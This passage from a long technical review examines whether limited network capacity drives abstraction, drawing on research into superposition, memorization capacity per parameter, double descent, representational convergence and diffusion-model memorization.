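Conklin and colleagues couldn't calculate the true information bottleneck curve for models with large vocabularies, so they used the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) as the bound, which they acknowledge is generally looser. When the input completely determines the target, the line matches the true curve until the curve levels off, but the current token doesn't determine the next one. In the earlier cloud example, the ratio is 0.39 for the code with two categories and 0.20 for the code that separates all four kinds. Both codes do about as well as possible with the bits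 they use, yet the coarser one scores almost twice as high. A rising ratio can therefore mean that a model is making fewer distinctions without becoming more efficient.

### Smaller models compress less

The comparison between model sizes bears most directly on the capacity threshold claim. The smallest model, OLMo2 with 1 billion parameters, completed the first phase, but then its position on the information plane oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin writes that a language model "has to forget" because it has no space to store all its training text, and that a lossy format "is forced to abstract". On a simple reading, this predicts the opposite result, that the smallest model should compress the most.

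Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. Two other families of models, SmolLM2 and Pythia, suggest that the amount of training data matters too. The ratios here are approximate and use each model's nominal size:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 43 | Still gaining information about the input |
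| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 4,000 | Drifts away from the bound |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 6,500 | Fails to approach the bound |

Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough, while the smaller one had much less data to compress than OLMo2. The two models with the most data for their size were the ones that failed to approach the bound. Five models from three families can't establish a rule, especially as they differ in design and training text as well as size. The number of tokens per parameter also relates to how much a model has to store in its parameters, while the estimates describe the activity of its layers.

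If there is a minimum size for compression, it is the opposite kind of threshold from the one in the step THRESHOLD. A model would start to compress well once it had enough capacity for its data, and too much data for its capacity would prevent this.

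## What networks do when a layer is too narrow for the data

Passing the same data through layers of different widths in a small network tests the effect of limited capacity more directly than comparing different language models. If limited capacity causes abstraction, narrower layers should represent more general concepts. But a narrow layer can also keep its specific features by giving them overlapping representations.

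### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied narrow layers in networks small enough to draw. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, and the network represents it as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with m units can have only m perpendicular directions, which don't interfere with one another. Superposition means storing more than m features as overlapping directions.

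The experiment works as follows:

1. Generate an input x with n features. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Squeeze the input into a layer with fewer units, m, by computing h = Wx.
3. Try to recover the input by computing x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
4. Adjust the weights W and the biases b to reduce the loss, L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

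Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features add more to the loss.

With five features and two units, which features the network stores and how it arranges them depend on how often the features occur. When all five are always present, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

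The ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, lets a network store two features in one unit. Suppose a unit stores "dog" as a positive value and "car" as a negative one. If a photograph contains only a dog, with a value of 0.8, the unit's activity is 0.8. The network then computes 0.8 for the dog and −0.8 for the car, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so there is no error. If the photograph also contains a car with a value of 0.5, the two partly cancel, and the network recovers 0.3 for the dog and zero for the car. This works well if dogs and cars rarely appear together.

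Without ReLU, the loss has approximately this form:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum is the loss from features the network leaves out, and the second, which runs over pairs of different features, is the loss from interference. Elhage and colleagues explain that in this linear version, the gain from storing an extra feature never makes up for the interference it adds.

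A direction shared by dogs and cars is not an abstraction, because it doesn't represent anything the two have in common. The networks even tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. A crowded layer of this kind pairs features because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are alike.

### Thresholds set by sparsity and importance

Elhage and colleagues also gave a one-unit layer two features and varied how common both were and how important the second was. The best arrangement switched abruptly between ignoring one feature and storing both in opposite directions, in the trained networks as well as in exact calculations of the loss.

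A simplified calculation gives the location of the switch. Suppose the features have importance 1 and I, where I is at most 1, and each is present with probability p. If the network ignores the less important feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both in opposite directions with zero bias, the only errors occur when both are present, and the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Storing both is better when

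p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If the two features are equally important, storing both is better when each is present less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%.

This is a real threshold, but its position depends on how common and how important the features are. The layer has one unit and the data have two features both below and above the threshold. The layer also starts to hold more features when each input contains fewer of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an overload of information triggers the change.

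In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 units, doubling the number of units just doubled the number of features the network learned. The network did not switch from specific features to general ones at any width.

Networks did merge features that were correlated. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-unit layer three pairs of features. The two features in a pair always appeared together, as fur and ears might in photographs of animals. When each pair appeared in less than about 5% of inputs, the network stored all six features. It merged one pair at about 5–15%, two at 15–20%, and all three at 25–50%. A merged pair kept the sum of its two features and lost the difference between them. For fur and ears, the sum would be a rough measure of how much of an animal is visible.

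Merging is the closest the toy model comes to abstraction caused by limited capacity. It happens only when features occur together and are common enough for packing to work badly. The researchers say features merge when there isn't enough space for all the correlated ones, but their experiment varied how common the features were, not the width of the layer. They also say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

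### Superposition and the width of language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted the toy model of superposition to explain why larger language models make smaller errors. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how training affected the lengths of the feature directions, and compared two regimes.

With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), so the benefit of extra width depends on the data.

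With strong superposition, the network represents all the features and its loss comes from their overlaps. Geometry limits how small these can be. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

This limit is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 directions, it is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000. The loss therefore falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower losses.

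Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions that the models use to produce different tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They found that the part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling a model's width cuts this part by about 47%.

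On this account, a narrower language model still represents its whole vocabulary, but with more interference. The loss changes smoothly with width, so these measurements don't support the step THRESHOLD. They are less informative about ABSTRACTION, because tokens are only a stand-in for concepts and a narrow model could merge a few groups of words without noticeably changing the average overlap. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, and Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that the layers' processing adds to the loss too. They also acknowledge that they haven't explained why language models use strong superposition.

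### A bottleneck that helps a network generalise

Other experiments seem to favour narrow layers. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict how a system would move next. Each of the six systems they used, which included the Lorenz system (a well-known example of chaos), was described by three changing numbers. They mapped these numbers into a ten-dimensional space with a random rotation and added some noise, so the network received ten noisy measurements of a three-variable system.

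As in *Invariance before structure*, 500 fixed units (the "reservoir") fed a small trainable layer, the bottleneck, which took weighted sums of their activity. A readout then predicted the next ten measurements from these sums. The researchers trained the network on random rotations of three of the systems, then tested it on new rotations and on the other three systems.

The network predicted new rotations and new systems well when it had the bottleneck. Without it, the network fitted the training data but failed on both. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for generalization in this task. This looks like strong support for CAUSE, since adding a narrow layer produced a representation the network could reuse on new systems.

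However, the narrowest bottlenecks generalized worst. As the researchers widened the bottleneck, the error on new rotations and new systems fell until the layer had ten units, the same as the number of input measurements, and then rose slightly. The layer's activity also matched the true three-dimensional state of the system best at ten units.

The readout probably explains this result, because it computes weighted sums of the layer's units. With a three-unit bottleneck, all its predictions lie in one fixed three-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space, but each random rotation places the system in a different slice. The readout can reach all of these slices only if the layer has at least ten units.

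A ten-unit bottleneck doesn't restrict these predictions. A network that predicts directly from the reservoir computes each of its ten predictions as a weighted sum of the 500 units, and a ten-unit layer can compute any ten such sums and pass them on. If the network without a bottleneck worked this way, both versions could have made the same predictions. The difference between them would then come from training, because the bottleneck learned by gradient descent over many rotations, while the readout used ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weighted sums. The experiment may show that learning a shared representation helps, but it doesn't show that limited capacity helps.

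The best bottleneck had ten units, but its activity varied mainly along three directions, matching the hidden system. The network therefore learned a simple description even though it had room for a more complicated one. This is partly because the data, apart from noise, also vary along only three directions.

### The causal emergence measure

Rajpal and Goodman also measured causal emergence, the extent to which a summary predicts its own future better than the separate parts do:

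Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yₜⁱ;Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is a three-number summary of the bottleneck's activity at time t, and Yₜⁱ is the activity of the i-th unit in the reservoir. The classic example is a flock of birds, whose centre may predict the flock's path better than any single bird's position does.

A positive Ψ is enough to show emergence, but a negative Ψ doesn't rule it out, because the calculation can subtract the same information many times. Suppose the summary provides 2 bits about its next state and each of the 500 units provides 0.01 bits about that state. The sum over units is 5 bits, so Ψ is −3, even if most units provide the same information. For this reason, Rajpal and Goodman mainly looked at how Ψ changed. Their estimates also assume normal distributions, so they capture only linear relationships.

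Like state-space compression in *Invariance before structure*, Ψ first fell during training and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Ψ rose further on harder tasks. Networks predicted better when the summary was good at predicting its own future. With that held equal, they also predicted better when individual units were worse at predicting the summary's future. Recordings from eight rats learning a maze showed a similar fall and rise in two brain regions.

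These results link generalization to information spread across many units. They don't show whether limited capacity plays a role, because Ψ contains no limit on what the layer can hold and nobody changed the capacity of the rats' brains. The researchers say it is unclear whether an emergent representation is necessary for generalization.

### Keeping what two senses share

The clearest evidence that a narrow layer favours general information comes from an older experiment with several senses. *Learning Abstract Representations through Lossy Compression of Multi-Modal Signals* (Wilmot, Baldassarre and Triesch, 2021) gives the example of a coffee cup. Only sight provides its colour and only touch its temperature, but both provide its shape. A code that kept the shape and dropped the rest would be useful for grasping many different cups.

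The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct an input after passing it through a narrow layer. In the basic version, two artificial senses shared four random numbers, and each had four more of its own. A separate random network for each sense scrambled its eight numbers into a longer input. The researchers varied the width of the narrow layer and measured how well other networks could recover the original numbers from that layer.

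The shared numbers were easier to recover than the private ones at every width. The difference was largest when the layer had fewer than 12 units, too few for all 12 independent numbers. This is because the loss counts errors on shared information once for each sense. If the network had to reconstruct the original numbers and could keep only four, keeping the shared ones would remove the error on eight of the 16 values, while keeping four private ones would remove it on only four. The difference grew with the number of senses.

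Wilmot and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated robot with two arms. The network received images of both arms, along with the joint positions and speeds of the right arm only. A narrow layer captured the right arm's position, which was available from both inputs. The left hand's position, available only from the images, could be recovered only when the layer had more than 14 units.

This experiment changes layer capacity while holding the data fixed, as a test of CAUSE requires. It supports SELECTION and part of ABSTRACTION, because the narrow code lost private detail first. But the wide codes also contained the shared information, so limited capacity didn't create it and only changed what other information was kept with it. The narrow code for the robot also kept the right arm's joint speeds, which only one sense provided, because they took little space to store. In another version,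 the network first predicted each sense from the other and then compressed those predictions. That removed most of the private information at any width, so limited capacity wasn't necessary for removing it. None of these tests measured whether the codes helped with a new task.

The toy models may explain why these layers dropped private detail instead of storing it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition works well only when most features are absent most of the time. The hidden numbers in the artificial senses were never absent, since all of them varied in every example. A narrow layer may therefore drop detail when its inputs are dense and overlap features when they are sparse.

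### Whether larger models have clearer concepts

Some researchers expect clear concepts to require plenty of capacity, which is the opposite of the capacity threshold claim. Elhage and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. On that definition, a concept that overlaps with others in a small network gets its own neuron in a sufficiently large one.

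Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, had earlier suggested a similar pattern for how easy networks are to interpret. A diagram in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) shows very simple models as easy to understand, stronger ones as passing through a "valley of confused abstractions", and still stronger ones as forming crisp concepts. This is weak evidence, because evhub warns at the start that the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and the LessWrong post *is the valley of confused abstractions real* describes the diagram as a vague intuition that seems to concern image-recognition networks. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists for language, where one-layer models are easier to interpret than large ones.

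Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks are converging on the same statistical model of the world. Their capacity hypothesis is that larger models are more likely to converge than smaller ones. If a best representation exists, two small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while two larger models can both come close to it.

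"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests whether vision and language models converge on similar representations, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the test finds the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten whose captions a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average fraction of images that appear in both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared images out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 images.

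*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate such scores. Some measures rise with the number of units even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

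They then checked how strongly each measure of agreement with vision models still rose with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

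Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so whether the whole structure converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global.

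Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, agreement between vision and language models fell if the number of neighbours stayed small and fixed, but remained stable if the neighbours made up 1% of the collection. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier may be other dogs in a small collection, but terriers in the same pose in a collection of millions. The models may therefore share broad categories but not finer distinctions. The paper also found that the trend levels off for the strongest recent language models.

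Newer evidence for convergence comes from how representations affect a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word (or each class, in an image classifier), the direction in a layer's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matched one model's directions to another's, including for words left out of the fitting.

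Convergence doesn't show that capacity is the cause. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may also converge because training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, and because networks favour simple solutions. They also found that language and vision models agreed more closely when captions were more detailed, so the information in the data matters too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the agreement fully, because a representation also depends on the data the model is processing.

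Agreement also does not prove that models share a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the usual tests could mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. In the earlier example of cows on grass, a cow detector and a grass detector would largely agree about which photographs are alike. Two vision models that recorded every pixel would agree perfectly without needing a concept of a cow.

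## What happens when training data outgrow a network's storage

Changing a layer's width tests only one of the two kinds of capacity. Researchers can test the other, storage capacity, by measuring how much a network's weights can hold and then adding training examples until the data exceed that amount. When language models are tested this way, memorization stops growing at about the same point that performance on new text starts to improve, which is the strongest direct evidence for the step THRESHOLD.

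### Measuring memorization by code length

Early estimates of storage concerned the perceptron, a single artificial unit that adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes or no. A large perceptron can usually learn arbitrary answers to about two random inputs per weight. Each answer is one bit, so it stores about two bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models trained on artificial facts also stored two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to eight bits.

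Morris and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure that separates memorization from generalization. If a model completes "17 × 24 =" with "408", it may have seen that line in training, or it may be able to multiply. They used code length, the number of bits needed to encode a text x with the help of a model's predictions, which is −log₂ p(x). They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general pattern:

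memorized bits = code length under the reference model − code length under the trained model

Morris and colleagues measure "unintended memorization" by subtracting the number of bits a trained model needs to encode a sentence from the number a reference model needs. If the reference model needs 200 bits and the trained model needs only 150, the trained model holds 50 bits about that sentence in particular. A negative result counts as zero. If the sentence contains a multiplication, the trained model's ability to multiply adds almost nothing to the count when the reference model can multiply too.

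The reference is exact for random strings, in which every token is equally likely and no string provides information about another. Any saving in code length must come from memorization. For example, a string of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general rule can shorten its code.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more random strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so larger models could memorize more. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can memorize about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

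### Why the estimates differ

Later estimates of storage capacity range from less than 1 bit per parameter to almost 4. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a small language model and on adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could learn a full list of random facts. *Local Redundancy* (2026) gives estimates for networks that handle images and time series. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic questions with random answers.

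| Study | What the networks memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *Local Redundancy*, time series | Synthetic series | 1.7 |
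| *Local Redundancy*, images | Synthetic images | 1.0 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

Some of the variation comes from how long the models were trained. Tan and colleagues' readings were 14–34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100. Storage also depends on where the weights are. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the layers that combine information from different tokens.

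Storage capacity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Most of a large language model's training text appears far fewer than 1,000 times during training, so the model probably stores less per parameter than these estimates suggest.

### Real text beyond the threshold

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, using a stronger model as the reference. As the training set grew towards a model's capacity, the model's test loss rose. Once the information in the training set exceeded that capacity, test loss and unintended memorization both fell. Larger models reached this point with larger training sets. The change therefore follows the ratio of data to capacity, as the step THRESHOLD requires.

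In 2025 the researchers wrote that "grokking" begins at this point. The word usually means generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. They dropped the term from the summary of the version presented at the 2026 ICML conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, and wrote instead that unintended memorization decreases as models begin to generalize.

Large language models are trained on far more data than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite such a model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 1,900 times its capacity. Text is redundant, but even if ideal compression reduced it to 1 bit per character, it would take up 875 gigabytes, about 240 times the model's capacity. The real excess is probably larger, because the model was trained on about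 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at four characters per token. The step EXCESS therefore clearly holds for storage.

The threshold is harder to define for text than for random strings, because the amount of information in a text depends on which patterns a network has already learned. Suppose a network has room for 300,000 bits and trains on 1,000 passages of 64 tokens. Before it has learned anything about language, it needs 11 bits per token, or 704,000 bits in all, which is more than it can hold. Once it has learned enough to need only 4 bits per token, the passages take 256,000 bits and fit. Morris and colleagues measured the information in their text with the reference model, so their calculation assumes a network that has already learned the general patterns.

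The fall in memorization also depends partly on how memorization is defined. Text counts as memorized only if the trained model encodes it in fewer bits than the reference model does. When a small model trains on more text than it can store, its predictions for much of that text become worse than the stronger reference model's, so measured memorization of those passages falls to zero whether or not the small model has formed any new concept.

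### Double descent

The rise and fall in test loss is an example of double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as a model grows. Statisticians traditionally expected the first fall, and then a rise as the model began to fit the noise in its data, but not the second fall. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes how this second fall happens as models become much larger than the data require. The peak comes near the point where a model can just fit all its training data. A similar peak can appear when the model stays the same and the training set grows, so more data temporarily makes the model worse.

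A straight line fitted to noisy measurements shows why. Suppose the true value is always 0, but someone measures −0.1 at x = 1 and 0.1 at x = 1.1. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, so exactly one line passes through both points. That line has a slope of 2 and predicts 7.9 at x = 5. With a hundred measurements, the errors would mostly cancel out. A model with many more adjustable numbers than measurements could fit the two points exactly in many ways, and standard training methods tend to find a fit that avoids extreme values. The error is worst in between, where the only exact fit may be an extreme one. In simulations of linear regression with 512 data points, *Memorizing without overfitting* found that test error grew without limit as the number of parameters approached 512.

 

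Each point in the simulations of *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) is an average over at least 1,000 runs, so a few unlucky samples did not cause the peak. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text diffusion models, which write by repeatedly correcting a sequence of tokens. Their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was very low while they memorized small training sets, rose as the sets grew, then fell again as the models began to generalize.

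### From data points to features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked inside a network as it went through this change. They trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, but on a limited number of examples. Each input had 10,000 possible features, of which about ten were present at a time, and the narrow layer had two units.

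With few examples, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the examples formed a regular polygon with one at each corner. The network was treating each example as a feature. With many examples, it arranged five of the real features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The test loss peaked at intermediate numbers of examples. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main result, although Jermyn's network needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original.

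Jermyn's further experiments point to a cause other than limited capacity, although this change looks like the one that the capacity threshold claim describes. If the network had switched because it ran out of room for data points, a stronger penalty on large weights should have made it switch sooner, but changing the penalty had no visible effect. Changing how often the features occurred did move the switch, which came when each feature had appeared about ten times. The network apparently needed examples of a feature in several combinations before it could separate that feature from the others. Jermyn cautioned that the pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden units.

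Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports a follow-up, presented as preliminary, in which researchers tried a range of learning rates. Memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, general features fit the training data better, and the best solution changed abruptly. In the earlier experiments, the network had switched to general features with far fewer examples, when a better memorizing solution still existed but training had failed to find it.

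The same follow-up contains some of the best evidence that crowding makes a network share information. Above about 1,000 examples, the inputs overlapped too much for the network to memorize each one exactly, and the memorizing solutions began to store clusters of examples that shared features. This grouping developed gradually between 1,000 and 500,000 examples, well before the abrupt change.

### Whether a shortage forces networks to share information

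Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer memorize each data point separately has to share information between data points, and that this leads to generalization. They call this "one theory", and their experiments don't test it directly.

The peak in test loss is weak evidence for it, because the peak also appears with their random strings, which have nothing in common for a model to learn. There too, it appears where the data begin to exceed capacity. A model that has memorized its training strings makes confident predictions about new ones, and these are nearly always wrong. Once it has too many strings to memorize, its predictions become less confident, so it makes fewer confident mistakes and its loss falls back towards the 11 bits per token of a random guess.

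Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They gave the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 completely random labels and trained networks of different widths. With random labels, the best possible prediction for a new photograph is equal probability for all ten classes, which gives a loss of about 3.3 bits. The average loss peaked at 12.5 bits near the width at which the networks could just fit their labels. When they averaged the predictions of networks sampled from eight noisy training runs, the loss fell to 3.3 bits and the peak disappeared. Much of the peak therefore comes from relying on a single network when many different ones fit the data.

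Real text does have patterns to learn, so part of the improvement there may well come from better generalization. But a lower test loss doesn't show whether the model has formed broader concepts or has better estimates of how often "of" comes before "the". Researchers could check by applying the cross-condition test of Bernardi and colleagues to models on either side of the peak. Adding text also gives a model more examples of each pattern, and in Jermyn's experiments the number of examples per pattern determined when the network switched.

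Basareh and colleagues provide better evidence that networks can use shared structure to save space. Some of their datasets contained symmetric facts, such as "A is a sibling of B" and "B is a sibling of A". Others contained facts that followed from two others, as "C is A's grandparent" follows from "B is A's mother" and "C is B's parent". With 360 or more facts, networks could learn all the structured facts at a smaller width than they needed for unrelated ones. But this happened only when the researchers tuned many training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, structured facts needed networks as wide as unrelated facts did, so a shortage of space was not enough to make the networks use the structure. The study also measured accuracy only on the training facts, so it doesn't show whether the networks could infer a missing one.

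Overloading a network can even make it store less. When Tan and colleagues trained adapters on several times more random strings than they could hold, some adapters memorized nothing measurable. The researchers also trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, either by imitating given answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. At the same accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation held about three times as much information about its particular examples as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Networks can therefore perform a general task equally well while memorizing very different amounts.

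### Generalization before memorization

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) challenge the idea that models memorize first and generalize once their storage is full. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence had six words, and the grammar fixed the order of the categories, except that one category could come first or last.

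Guessing each word at random takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits per sentence. A model that has learned only the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of the movable category and log₂ 10 bits for each word, for a total of 20.9 bits. If a model needs fewer bits than this for a training sentence, it must have memorized something about that sentence.

Early in training, the code lengths for training and new sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits in networks of all three sizes. The larger networks then went below 20.9 bits on training sentences and got worse on new ones, while the smallest network stayed close to 20.9 bits on both. All three networks learned the categories before memorizing many sentences, so filling their storage did not trigger the learning. Limited capacity may still have helped the smallest network by preventing it from replacing what it had learned with memorized sentences.

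These results are compatible with the measurements of Morris and colleagues, who compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. A model with a small training set might learn general patterns first and still end up storing mostly memorized detail. But the results do contradict the idea that a model starts to generalize only once its storage is full.

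Song and Ye tested whether generalization requires a shortage of storage. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For the prime 113, memorizing the answers to the 6,328 training questions takes about 43,300 bits, which by their estimate requires about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that learned the general rule were slightly below this size, and much smaller ones did badly on both training and test questions. Somewhat larger models could have memorized every answer, but they learned the rule just as quickly. This is evidence against CAUSE, at least for a task with such a simple rule.

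### Differences between large models

The threshold can't explain why one large language model forms better concepts than another, because both are far beyond it. If the compressed training text takes up 875 gigabytes, as estimated earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on about 240 times as much data as it can store, and a model with 70 billion on about 28 times as much. If a greater excess produced more abstraction, the smaller model should have the more general concepts.

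Limited storage has a simpler effect on factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked language models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, although reasoning and other skills have improved a great deal at a given size. A smaller model thus knows fewer obscure facts, but its size limits its skills much less strictly.

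Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain which patterns a smaller model misses. In their simplified setting, a network learns several tasks at once, and each feature has a utility:

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to that task

A network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a feature's importance to its task multiplied by the task's share of the data. Suppose one feature has an importance of 1 in a task that makes up 1% of the data, and another has an importance of 0.05 in a task that makes up half of it. Their utilities are 0.01 and 0.025, so a network with room for only one keeps the minor feature of the common task. Smaller networks briefly learned rare tasks, then lost them as they trained on common ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added rare and complex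 tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned those tasks.

This supports SELECTION, since a network short of capacity drops whatever reduces its average loss least, though the features it drops can be general ones. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed artificial biographies into web text and found that models below a critical size memorized almost none of them, while slightly larger models memorized most. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from biographies that made up 20% of its training data, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, because the model uses its limited space for whatever reduces its overall loss most. Storing the biographies is worthwhile only when the model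 is large enough or they make up a large enough share of the data.

They found the same kind of threshold for a general skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. The coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million questions, so a model could not do well by memorizing the answers it had seen. Models below a critical size failed to learn the skill, and accuracy rose sharply above that size, so in this case too little capacity prevented abstraction.

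## The point at which image generators stop copying their training data

An image generator that has memorized its training images produces near-copies of them, so researchers can see memorization in the output. The same kind of model, trained on enough images, produces new ones. For one idealised type of generator, the change happens at an exact amount of information, which makes it a good case for testing the step THRESHOLD.

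### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps, each of which removes a little of the noise. A network, the denoiser, learns to do this from training images with different amounts of noise added, by estimating the original image each time. Its loss is the squared error, so its best estimate is an average of all the originals that could lie behind the noisy image, weighted by how probable each one is. If the only possible originals are N training images x₁, …, x_N, the ideal denoiser turns a noisy image y into

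Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the noisy image and a training image, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose there are two training images, a cup and a shoe, and the noisy image's squared distance to the cup is 1 less than its squared distance to the shoe. When σ = 1, the cup gets 62% of the weight and the shoe gets 38%. When σ = 0.3, the cup gets 99.6%. Each step moves the image towards the weighted average, and so towards whichever training image has more weight. When the noise is gone, the process has reproduced one of the training images.

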